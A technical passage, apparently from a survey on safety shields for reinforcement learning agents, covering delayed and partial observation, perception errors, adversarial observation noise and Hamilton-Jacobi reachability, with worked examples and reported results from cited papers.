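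Suppose the delay is one round, the shield's last observation puts the robot at (3, 4), and the pending action is Up. The robot has moved to (3, 5), and a push may then have taken it to any neighbouring field. If it is back at (3, 4), Right would take it into the forbidden field (4, 4), and standing still would let the environment push it there. If it is at (4, 5), Down would take it into (4, 4). Only Up and Left are safe from every field the robot could be in.

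Each of these two actions has 25 possible outcomes, because the environment has five options in each of two rounds. If the robot goes Left, the field (2, 5) appears five times in the list, because five pairs of environment moves lead there.

According to the thesis, the two measures disagree here, with controllability favouring Left and robustness favouring Up. The published figures contain errors, however. The controllability averages are 74/26 for Left and 73/26 for Up, although there are only 25 outcomes. The robustness comparison is between Up and Right, which isn't a safe action. Counting the outcomes again gives:

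| Average over the 25 outcomes | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Fields to the nearest forbidden field | 2.76 | 3.00 |
| Robustness value in rounds | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Controllability value | no finite limit | no finite limit |

The robustness values are smaller than the distances in fields because the robot and the environment can each move one field towards danger in a round. Left is better by both measures of distance.

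Controllability doesn't favour either action. From all 50 outcomes, the robot can stay safe without looking by always going Left. The environment can cancel each step, but it can never push the robot further right than where it started the round, so it can't force the robot into a forbidden field from any of these positions. The example therefore doesn't show the measures favouring different actions.

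The thesis is also wrong that the robot can tolerate a delay of two rounds from every permitted field, because it can't from (5, 5). With that delay, the robot has to choose three actions before it sees any of the environment's moves. The only safe way to begin is to go Right twice. The robot may then be at (5, 5), (6, 6) or (7, 7), among other fields, and no third action is safe from all three:

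- Left or Down from (5, 5) takes it next to (4, 4), and the environment can push it in.
- Up from (6, 6) takes it into (6, 7).
- Right from (7, 7) has no effect because of the wall, so going Right or standing still lets the environment push it into (6, 7).

The mistake seems to come from a shortcut in the thesis. The thesis checks that the pending actions take the robot far enough from the forbidden fields, but not that the robot then has a safe next action.

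A case where the measures disagree is easy to construct. Suppose a shield without delay has to choose between two safe replacements, one leading to k1 in the corridor and the other to the bridge. The robustness value favours the corridor by 101 to 1, while controllability favours the bridge. If observations later start arriving one round late, only an agent on the bridge can still guarantee its safety.

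A shield built for a delay of one round would already have excluded the corridor as unsafe, so this choice would never arise. The choice of measure therefore affects safety only if the real delay is longer than the engineers planned for.

### Why the two measures usually agreed

The two kinds of post-shield that Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested in the treasure grid probably agreed so often because the child is both the source of danger and what the robot sees late. After three rounds, the child is at most three fields from where the robot last saw it. When the child is far away, the robot is far from a collision and doesn't need to know exactly where the child is.

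The robot is also faster than the child, so it often has an action that is safe wherever the child might be. The agent in the corridor has no such action when it reaches a room. The fact it needs to know doesn't exist until one round before it has to act, so no earlier observation could have helped.

Some real tasks look more like the corridor. A delivery robot may meet a person in a narrow hallway, where each has to move to one side. Even if the robot saw the person from 50 metres away, avoiding a collision may depend on which way the person steps at the last moment. The delay is much less serious if the robot can stop and wait, but if it can't stop in time, its earlier distance from the person is a poor guide to whether it can avoid a collision. The results from the treasure grid are therefore weak evidence that distance would work as well in such a task.

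### What distance still guarantees

Distance does guarantee time. Suppose the last state the agent saw has a robustness value of $r$ and the delay is $\delta$ rounds. If $r$ is greater than $\delta$, the agent is still in the winning region, and it will remain there for at least another

$$r - \delta - 1$$

rounds, whatever it and the environment do. In the corridor with a delay of one round, an agent that last saw k1 has 99 such rounds left. This is enough to enter a room but not to act there.

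That time helps if the delay is temporary. If a network fault delays the agent's observations for 50 rounds and then clears, the agent in the corridor will see normally again before it reaches a room. A human supervisor could also use the time to stop it. If the delay is permanent and nobody steps in, the agent will eventually have to guess.

Distance can also help an agent that chooses at random. Suppose the agent has to match the environment's choice of L or R in every round but sees that choice one round late. It starts with ten lives, loses one for each wrong guess and gets all ten back for each correct one. The robustness value at the start is 10, but no deterministic strategy can guarantee safety, because every guess might be wrong. An agent that tosses a coin each time dies only after ten wrong guesses in a row, which takes 2,046 rounds on average. It would last two rounds on average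 with one life and about 2.1 million with twenty.

This depends on the agent being able to recover. If correct guesses didn't restore any lives, ten lives would last only 20 rounds on average.

Cano Córdoba mentions that engineers can add a buffer zone around the unsafe states, so that the agent must always stay at least a certain distance away. In the game with ten lives, an agent that sees without delay can satisfy even the strictest buffer, because it never has to lose a life. With a delay of one round, however, it could lose all ten lives in the first ten rounds. Engineers who checked the buffer only in the game without delay would miss this risk, because in that game the agent can always stay ten rounds from danger.

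## What happens when the agent sees only part of the world?

An agent whose sensor readings arrive late eventually learns which state it was in, but an agent with poor sensors may never find out. A camera can't see round a corner, and a sensor with limited precision gives the same reading in several places. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors show it in a state. If two states share an observation and the agent has no other way to tell them apart, it has to treat them the same.

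### Safe states that are lost together

Suppose there are two tunnels, left and right, each with 100 states numbered by their distance from the exit. Every action moves the agent one state closer to the exit until it reaches state 1. There it must play L in the left tunnel and R in the right tunnel. The correct action makes the agent safe forever, and the wrong one leads directly to an unsafe state. The tunnels look identical, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in.

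If the agent knew which tunnel it was in, it could stay safe from all 200 states, and state 100 has a robustness value of 100 in either tunnel. Without that knowledge, it will reach state 1 and have no action that is safe in both tunnels. It can't guarantee its safety even from state 100, because it observes nothing on the way that tells the two tunnels apart.

The agent would be safe if it had seen itself enter the left tunnel and remembered this. A memoryless strategy is therefore no longer enough, as Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) point out in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*. Without that memory, tossing a coin would save the agent half the time, as in the corridor. But according to the same paper, an agent can stay safe with probability 1 only where some deterministic strategy already guarantees its safety.

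### Tracking every possible state

The agent's *knowledge set* contains every state it could be in, given its observations and its own actions so far. If the set is $K$, the agent plays $a$ and then observes $o$, the new set is

$$K' = \mathrm{Post}_a(K) \cap \gamma(o),$$

where $\mathrm{Post}_a(K)$ contains every state that play can reach from $K$ after action $a$, and $\gamma(o)$ contains every state with observation $o$.

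For example, suppose fog on the cliff makes a2 and a3 look the same, but the walker still recognises a1 and a4. The walker starts in a1 and plays R, which leads only to a2. If it then plays L, the wind can move it to a1 or a3, which the walker can tell apart. It can always work out its position this way, so it keeps all its safe actions despite the fog. A walker without memory would have to avoid R in both a2 and a3.

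In thicker fog, where all states look the same, the walker's knowledge set after playing R and then L is {a1, a3}. R would be safe in a1 but not in a3, so the walker has to play L.

We can find out which knowledge sets are safe by treating each one as a state of a new game. A set is lost if it contains an unsafe state, or if, whatever action the agent takes, the environment can produce an observation that leads to a lost set. The agent always knows its own knowledge set, so the ordinary attractor computation solves the new game. John Reif described this construction for safety games in 1984. Chatterjee and colleagues extended it to many other goals and proved that the agent can guarantee a win in the original game exactly when it can in the new one.

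As under delay, checking that an action is safe in every member of the set is not enough. In state 100 of the tunnels, L and R are both safe whichever tunnel the agent is in, but both lead to another lost set.

### The cost of not knowing

A game with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ knowledge sets, which is over a billion for 30 states. Chatterjee and colleagues found a way to avoid listing them all. If the agent can win with a knowledge set, it can also win with any non-empty subset of it, because it can follow the same strategy and ignore the extra information. An algorithm therefore needs to store only the winning sets that are not contained in other winning sets. In the thick fog on the cliff, the set {a1, a2, a3} represents all seven winning sets.

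This often saves work, but the worst case still takes exponential time. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether the agent can be sure of reaching a goal is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The same question takes linear time when the agent can see the whole state.

The proof shows why hidden information makes games so much harder. The agent has to simulate a computer by announcing the symbols on the computer's memory tape, while the environment secretly watches one cell. The agent loses if it announces a wrong symbol for that cell, and since it doesn't know which cell the environment is watching, it has to get every cell right. The game graph therefore only needs to record one cell to force the agent to simulate the whole tape correctly.

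### Delay and distance with knowledge sets

*Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann, 2023) describes delay as a special type of partial information. We can turn a delayed game into a game with partial information by letting each state record the last few rounds of play and showing the agent only the oldest entry. The last state seen and the pending actions then determine the knowledge set.

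When the agent sees each state $\delta$ rounds late, there is at most one knowledge set for each combination of a last observed state and $\delta$ pending actions. Under partial observation in general, any set of states may be a knowledge set, and the agent may never receive the missing information.

Distance from danger also needs a new definition, because the agent no longer has a single known position. There are at least three options:

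- **Nearest member:** take the smallest robustness value in the knowledge set.
- **Average:** take the mean robustness value, as Cano Córdoba's shields do under delay.
- **Distance to a lost set:** count the fewest rounds in which play could lead to a knowledge set from which the agent can't guarantee safety.

| What the agent knows | Nearest member | Average | Distance to a lost set |
|---|---|---|---|
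| It is in a1 or a3, in thick fog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It is in state 100 of one of the tunnels | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The same, but a sign in state 50 names the tunnel | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The nearest member's distance and the average distance are the same with and without the sign, although the agent's ability to guarantee its safety depends on the sign. Only the distance to a lost set reflects this difference. It is never larger than the nearest member's distance, because a knowledge set is lost as soon as one of its members is. But computing it requires solving a game over knowledge sets, and this game can be exponentially large. The nearest member's distance takes much less computation.

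### Shields that track possible states

If the environment acts at random instead of against the agent, the model is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. Each state can produce several observations with fixed probabilities. The agent can keep a *belief*, which gives the probability of being in each state. The states with a probability above zero form the *belief support*, which is the same as the knowledge set.

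There are infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports. If the agent must avoid all risk, only the support matters, because a 1% chance of being in a state where an action is fatal rules out that action just as a 50% chance does.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) uses this to build shields for deep learning agents. The shield tracks the belief support and allows an action only if every possible next support is winning. This requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. For rules that only forbid states, the model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every one that can.

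The researchers tested the shields in six grid worlds with five learning algorithms. In one, called Obstacle, the agent must cross a field of traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move will take it. It can observe only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. In another, called Evade, the agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it, and can see only nearby squares unless it spends a turn scanning the whole grid. Computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds.

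The table shows results for REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, over 5,000 training episodes. The counts are averages over the six worlds, and an agent can violate the rule at most once per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradually phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

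During the gradual phase-out, the probability that the shield checked an action fell from 1 to 0, so it still prevented some violations. Afterwards, the agent broke the rule far less often than one that had lost its shield suddenly. Removing a shield gradually could therefore be practical where an occasional violation is tolerable, but nothing then guarantees that the agent will follow the rule.

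Carr and colleagues also tested whether it is enough to tell the agent where it might be. They gave some agents the belief support as an extra input, without a shield. This *state estimator* often helped the agents learn faster, but it didn't stop them from taking unsafe actions. It summarises what has happened so far, whereas a shield also accounts for what could happen next.

An appendix to the 2022 version of the paper, by Carr, Junges and colleagues, describes how such an agent went wrong in Obstacle. The agent's information narrowed its position to one of two columns. Moving south was very useful from one column but risked a collision from the other. The agent rated south as the best action overall, took it, and hit a trap on its next move south. An agent that maximises its average reward may take such a risk, but the shield would have blocked it.

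In another test, an unshielded agent received its observation, the belief support and a list of the actions a shield would allow. It still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. The list didn't restrict what the unshielded agent could do, so the agent would at least have had to learn to follow it first.

The shields helped less in Evade. An agent choosing at random reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, so rewards remained rare. The shield also blocked moves that would rarely have caused a collision, which made little difference to the average reward. In a refuelling task with very short episodes, the unshielded agent did better because it risked running out of fuel, while the shielded agent turned back to recharge.

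### Building a shield from smaller parts

The number of belief supports limits how large a world these shields can handle. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. The combined shield allows an action only if every part's shield allows it.

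| World | States in the full model | Time for a single shield | Time for the combined shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6×6 | 37 | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Obstacle, 16×16 | 257 | 6,314 seconds | 1,504 seconds |
| Obstacle, 20×20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 seconds |
| Intercept, 16×16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 seconds |

In Intercept, the agent has to catch a robot before it leaves the grid. The times show that the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. The single shield failed on a version of Obstacle with only 401 states, probably because the agent observes so little that it cannot tell many positions apart.

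The 2025 paper proves that no action allowed by the combined shield can lead to an unsafe state, but not that the shield always allows an action. If we made each tunnel in the earlier example a separate part, both shields would allow every action until state 1. There, one would allow only L and the other only R, so the combined shield would allow nothing. An agent may cope with this if it can stop and call for help, but not if it has to act.

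*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends shields to teams in which each agent sees only part of the world. Each agent gets its own shield, and in tests some combinations often reached their targets without collisions.

### When observations are wrong

The observations discussed so far have been incomplete but never false. A neural network that estimates the state from camera images can be wrong. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the example of a car whose lane detection fails in fog. A controller that is provably safe with perfect perception is no longer guaranteed to be safe when it relies on such a network.

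Knowledge sets can handle observation errors if the errors have a known limit. Each state has a set of possible observations, and the environment picks one of them. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this model is equivalent to an ordinary game with partial observation in which each state also records the current observation. If the limit is correct, the true state is always in the knowledge set, and the guarantee holds even if every error comes at the worst possible moment.

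Suppose the walker on the cliff has a position sensor that is wrong by at most one place. The walker plays L in a2, so it is in a1 or a3. If the sensor reads a1, the walker can't be in a3, which is two places away. If the sensor reads a2, the walker could be in either place, so it must play L again.

Now suppose that the sensor is wrong by two places just once, and shows a1 when the walker is in a3. The knowledge set becomes {a1}, so the shield allows R at the edge. Even if the walker plays L and the sensor then works perfectly, the danger remains:

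1. L takes the walker to a2, but the shield still places it in a1. The correct reading of a2 is within one place of a1, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.
2. If the walker plays R, it moves to a3, but the shield places it in a2. The correct reading of a3 again seems consistent.
3. The shield now allows R, and the wind can carry the walker to a4.

A single error beyond the limit can therefore invalidate the guarantee long after the sensor has recovered. Sometimes a later reading rules out every state in the knowledge set. The empty set proves that an assumption was wrong, but this may happen too late for the agent to avoid an unsafe state.

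### Errors that are rare but have no limit

A neural network's error often has no useful limit, because the network may occasionally confuse almost any two states. If the knowledge set includes every state that could have produced the image, the agent may have no action that is safe in all of them. Researchers have therefore turned to guarantees that hold only with some probability.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The paper uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that replaces the network's single guess of the aircraft's state with a set of guesses. Calibration data determine how large the set must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set.

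This probability is reliable only if the images the agent sees resemble the calibration data. But the agent's actions affect what it sees. If it drifts towards the edge of the taxiway more often than the aircraft in the calibration data did, the sets may contain the true state less often than the probability indicates.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates how often the network misreads each state. These error rates don't depend on how often the agent visits each state. The method calculates a confidence interval for each rate and tracks every belief consistent with these intervals. The shield allows an action only if it is safe with probability at least $\beta$ under all of these beliefs.

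In their worked example, there are two states, and the probability of being in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the least favourable case, the new probability of state 1 is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54.$$

In the most favourable case it is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when $\beta$ is 0.5 but blocks it when $\beta$ is 0.6.

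If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the agent stays safe for $H$ rounds with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that an action allowed under perfect perception keeps the agent in the safe region for one more round. The bound falls quickly as $H$ grows. Even with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the highest value tested, it guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 rounds. Guaranteeing a 99% chance over the same period would require a $\beta$ of about 0.9995.

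The next table shows the percentage of 200 runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck because the shield blocked every action. Each shield used the setting that gave it the fewest failures.

| What the shield uses | Taxiing aircraft | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest reading | 8.5 / 91.5 | about 1–2 / 98–99 |
| One belief, from the estimated error rates | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52 |
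| All beliefs within the intervals | 25.5 / 21.5 | 6 / 80 |
| The belief support, as in the 2023 shields | almost all stuck | about 1–2 / 98–99 |

For the aircraft, no belief support was winning, because a shield that uses only supports treats a one-in-10,000 possibility like an even chance. Using all beliefs within the intervals reduced failures in both tasks, but only 14% of Obstacle runs finished safely, compared with 32% for the shield that used a single belief. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to a stuck agent, since an aircraft can stop and wait for a pilot on a taxiway but not in the air.

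The calculation also became too slow for the two larger tasks. In one, a modified refuelling task, the shield that used only the latest reading finished about 97% of runs safely, while a faster approximation of the interval method got stuck in every run at the setting with the fewest failures. In the other, balancing a pole on a cart, the readings almost determined the state, and all the shields that were fast enough to run did about equally well.

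The intervals don't protect against changes in the environment that push the true error rates outside them. Fog could do this if the researchers collected their images in clear weather, and more clear-weather data would make the problem worse by narrowing the intervals.

### When an adversary alters what the agent sees

An attacker can choose the observation errors that do the most damage. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses a common model in which the adversary can shift each number in the agent's observation by up to $\varepsilon$ but does not change the true state. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that such limited changes can make controllers violate safety rules they were trained to follow.

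A shield built on knowledge sets keeps its guarantee against an attacker who picks the worst observation within the limit, because it assumes the environment does exactly that. A shield built on error rates loses its guarantee, because if a network misreads a certain state 1% of the time, an attacker may be able to cause that misreading whenever the agent is there. Scarbro and Mangal tested error rates chosen to cause as many failures as possible, but the rates had to lie within the intervals and stay the same throughout each run. With the interval shield, the aircraft's failure rate rose only from 25.5% to 27%, but the share of stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 34.5%.

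Tracking every possible state may be impractical for agents with many continuous sensor readings. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead adds random noise to each observation before the agent acts on it. A small shift by the attacker then changes the probabilities of the agent's actions only slightly, so one can calculate a lower bound on the agent's performance. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the attacker's changes over the whole episode, so the attacker can concentrate them on one critical moment or spread them out. The performance bound covers both cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids every unsafe state.

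## How are these measures computed in continuous or unknown worlds?

A car is 50 metres from a wall and travelling at 30 metres per second. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall. A second car is only 10 metres from the wall, but it is travelling at 5 metres per second and can stop in about 2 metres. Judged by physical distance, the first car looks five times as safe as the second, even though only the second can stop in time.

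On a game graph, the attractor computation would find that the first car is doomed. But position and speed vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to work through. We may not even have a formula that predicts how a complicated robot moves. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* extends the safety game to continuous states, and reinforcement learning can approximate the solution from experience.

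### From signed distance to a safety value

The *signed distance* $g(x)$ of a state $x$ is its distance to the edge of the unsafe set, positive outside the set and negative inside it. For the cars, it is the gap to the wall. For two aircraft, the unsafe set might contain every state in which they are less than five miles apart.

Signed distance describes only the current state. The *safety value* $V(x)$ is the smallest signed distance ever reached from state $x$ when the agent tries to keep that minimum high and the environment tries to lower it. Researchers call the environment's moves the *disturbance*. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) counts wind gusts, hostile agents and unmodeled friction as disturbances.

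The first car has a safety value of 50 − 75 = −25, because it would come to rest 25 metres past the front of the wall if nothing stopped it. The second has a value of about 8. Now suppose the road may be wet, so that full braking slows a car by anything between 4 and 6 metres per second squared. The worst disturbance always picks 4, and a car at distance $d$ and speed $v$ has the value

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{8}.$$

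A car 80 metres away and travelling at 30 metres per second would stop with 5 metres to spare on a dry road, but its safety value is −32.5.

When time runs in rounds, the safety value satisfies an equation that Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

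Here $u$ is the agent's action, $d$ is now the disturbance, and $f(x,u,d)$ is the next state. The value is the smaller of the current signed distance and the best value the agent can secure for the next round.

The disturbance moves after the controller, as the environment does on a game graph. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that this order means the guarantee covers the worst case, not that the wind reacts to the pilot.

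The winning region is the set of states where $V(x) \ge 0$. Such a state is not unsafe now, and some action keeps the next value at 0 or above whatever the disturbance does. The agent can choose such an action at every step, so it can stay safe forever. If $V(x)$ is negative, the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set, where the signed distance is below 0.

The size of the safety value measures how close to danger the agent must expect to come, even if it plays well. It doesn't count rounds or mistakes. In the cliff example, suppose a1 to a4 have signed distances 4, 3, 2 and 1, and X has −1. The safety values of a1 to a4 are then 4, 2, 2 and −1. The walker can stay in a1, so a1 keeps its 4, but a2 gets only 2 because the wind can push the walker from there to a3.

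A shield can use the value directly by allowing an action only if the next value is at least 0 under every disturbance. Suppose a car on the wet road is 60 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and a round lasts half a second. If the car coasts, it will be 50 metres from the wall and need up to 50 metres to stop, so the shield only just allows coasting. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it will be 49.75 metres from the wall and need up to 55.1 metres to stop, so the shield blocks this action.

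### The cost of a grid

In continuous time, the equation for $V$ becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. The classical way to solve it is to lay a grid over the states, start with the signed distance at every grid point, and work backwards in time. The car needs a two-dimensional grid, with one dimension for distance and one for speed. Each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points.

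*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports times for a fast new solver on one graphics card. With 51 grid points per variable, a pursuit game with three variables has about 133,000 grid points and takes 9 milliseconds to solve. A game with four variables has 6.8 million and takes 220 milliseconds.

Six variables would require 17.6 billion points. Even if the time per point stayed the same, one solution would take about ten minutes, and storing a single number per point would take 70 gigabytes, but the card used in the tests had only 20. The method cannot handle a walking robot with 36 variables, because a grid with only two points per variable would already have 69 billion points. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) report in their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that grids had been practical for at most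 six variables. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the grid their solver uses still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Speed still matters for small problems. Engineers used to compute the value once, before the robot started, so the guarantee became outdated if the wind or the ground changed. A solver that takes milliseconds can recompute the value as conditions change, but the result is still approximate. In four dimensions, the faster low-precision arithmetic changed the safety classification of up to 0.1% of grid cells, and Weekly and Bayen recommend treating a thin band along the boundary of the safe set as uncertain.

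### Learning the value from experience

A neural network that takes a state and returns an estimate of $V$ can replace the grid, which avoids storing a number for every combination of variables. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) showed how to train such a network by reinforcement learning. After each round, the program compares the estimate for the old state with the signed distance there and the estimate for the new state, then adjusts the old estimate towards what the equation requires. Training needs examples of moves but no formula for $f$. According to Ganai and colleagues, the 2019 tests included no disturbance, and the largest system tested was a simulated running robot with 18 variables.

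The equation above is unsuitable for this kind of learning because it has many solutions. If no signed distance is below −100, a network that returns −100 for every state satisfies the equation exactly, so nothing would ever correct it. The true safety value is the largest solution, but an update that only compares neighbouring states can't tell which solution it has found. Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With a disturbance included, the discounted equation is

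$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

We can read $\gamma$ as the probability that play continues for another round. If play stops, the signed distance at that moment is the result. The discount makes the equation a *contraction*, so applying it to any two estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its former size. All starting estimates therefore converge to the same solution when the equation is applied repeatedly.

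That solution is not the true safety value. Suppose an agent is certain to enter an unsafe state in $n$ rounds and can do nothing about it. Its signed distance is 1 until then and −1 afterwards. The true safety value is −1 from the start, but the discounted value is

$$V_n = 1 - 2\gamma^n.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is positive when the disaster is seven or more rounds away, so the equation gives a doomed agent a safe value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same happens from 69 rounds, and with $\gamma = 0.999$ from 693. Mixing in the present distance can only raise the result, so the exact discounted value is never below the true one, and discounting never makes a safe state look unsafe.

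Programs usually raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, which reduces the distortion but also weakens the contraction. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, instead multiply each future signed distance by a factor that shrinks with time. The factor is positive, so the sign doesn't change. They derive the result for reaching a target without a disturbance and note that avoiding a set is analogous. However, for an agent doomed in 50 rounds, a factor of 0.9 per round turns −1 into about −0.005, and a slightly inaccurate network could easily get the sign wrong.

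### How wrong a learned value can be

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such errors on a humanoid robot in *λ-Reachability*. The network predicted whether the robot would later fall or be hit while following one fixed walking policy, with no adversary. The table shows how often the network classified a state as safe when a violation followed. The first method applies the discounted equation one round at a time. The second takes the worst signed distance over a random number of rounds, up to 200, before using the network's own estimate.

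| Test | One round at a time | Many rounds at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 60% | 6% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60% | 6% |
| Real robot, pushed on flat ground | 45% | 20% |
| Real robot, balls thrown at it | 72% | 31% |

One-round updates do badly partly because each update carries information about a fall back only one round. Training lasted just 2,000 steps, so some of the gap may reflect slow learning rather than a limit of the equation. The difference between simulation and reality is more worrying. On flat ground, the better method's rate of false claims rose from 0.2% in simulation to 20% on a real robot with noisy sensors.

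### Training against a learned adversary

The discounted equation also contains a minimum over disturbances, and for a robot with many joints there are too many to try them all. Researchers therefore train a second agent to find the worst one. Oh and colleagues use three networks:

- The *critic* estimates the safety value after a given state, action and disturbance.
- The *controller* learns actions that raise the critic's estimate.
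- The *adversary* sees the controller's action and learns disturbances that lower the estimate.

The adversary learns faster than the controller, so it stays close to the best response as the controller changes. But an adversary trained against only one controller may respond badly to actions that this controller never takes. Oh and colleagues therefore train it further against controllers saved from many training runs.

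The result was tested on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The adversary could push the robot's body at any point and in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons, and the robot failed if a corner of its body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. A policy that only tried to walk forwards stayed safe in 16% of trials.

The simplest way to protect the robot is to let this policy act until the critic predicts a negative value, then switch to the controller trained for safety. This raised the share of safe trials to only 38%. Switching at the last moment would be enough if the value were exact, but a small error in a learned value at the boundary leaves no time to recover. The robot also kept switching between the two controllers and hardly moved forwards.

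Oh and colleagues' method intervenes earlier and more gently by limiting how much of the safety value the robot may lose in one round. If the limit is 10%, for example, a robot with a value of 1 may only take actions that leave it with at least 0.9 in the worst case. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to the action the walking policy proposed. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials and walked steadily.

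This is strong evidence that the gentler filter works better with an imperfect value. It is weaker evidence that the robot is safe against *every* permitted push, because the adversary is also a neural network and may not have found the worst push. An inverted pendulum has only two variables, so Oh and colleagues could compare its learned safe set with a grid solution and found that they nearly matched, but no such check exists for the four-legged robot.

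Adversarial training can also be unstable, since each network learns while the others change. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) avoids separate networks for the two players by deriving both their moves from a single learned value. It corrects this value with simulated games in which one player searches for better moves while the other follows the current estimate. This requires a formula for how the robot moves, which the method of Oh and colleagues does not need.

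Without a formula or a simulator, the agent can learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) lets the adversary alter this model's predictions within limits calibrated from data, so the adversary represents the model's possible errors. This resembles the robust shields that allow for uncertain transition probabilities, except that the states are the network's internal summaries.

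### Repairing false claims of safety

An error in a learned value matters most near 0. On the wet road, accelerating would give the car a true safety value of about −5.4 metres. A network that overestimates it by 6 metres would return 0.6, and a shield that relies on the network would allow the action. An error in the other direction would only make the car brake unnecessarily. If engineers knew the network was never wrong by more than 6 metres, they could require an estimate of at least 6 metres, but an ordinary neural network comes with no such bound.

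Testing can miss the errors entirely. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task and chose the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, but a *verifier*, a program that searches for an input on which a network breaks a given rule, then found unsafe inputs for all five.

A verifier can also prove that no such input exists in a given region. Corsi and colleagues split the possible inputs into regions, use random samples to guess which are safe, and have the verifier check each guess. The shield then needs to run only in the regions not proven safe. Running it at every step made the agents 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed at most 11% of their actions. The proof shows that the network follows a rule, such as never turning left when an obstacle is close on the left,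 but not that the rule is sufficient for safety or that the sensors are right. Verifying neural networks is also NP-complete, so verifying large ones may take too long.

Statistical bounds scale better because they require only test runs. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. After its 50 safe trials, the four-legged robot's failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at the same confidence. Engineers can raise the value the shield requires and retest with fresh runs until the bound is low enough. But the bound holds only for starting states and disturbances like those in the tests, and an adversary looks for unusual ones. Simulated runs also would not have revealed how much worse the humanoid's network performed on the real robot.

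The third option is to check each decision while the agent is running. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) treats the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" whose proposals a supervisor has to approve. For the car, the supervisor could simulate the proposed action followed by full braking on the wettest permitted road. If the simulated car stops before the wall, the action is safe even if the network's estimate was wrong, because the supervisor has found a complete plan for stopping in time. If it doesn't, the real car brakes immediately, which the previous check showed would stop it before the wall.

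Passing this check proves the car is safe only because the worst disturbance is obvious. For a walking robot, the simulation has to use a learned adversary, so passing is good evidence of safety but not proof. The simulator must also match the world and run faster than real time.

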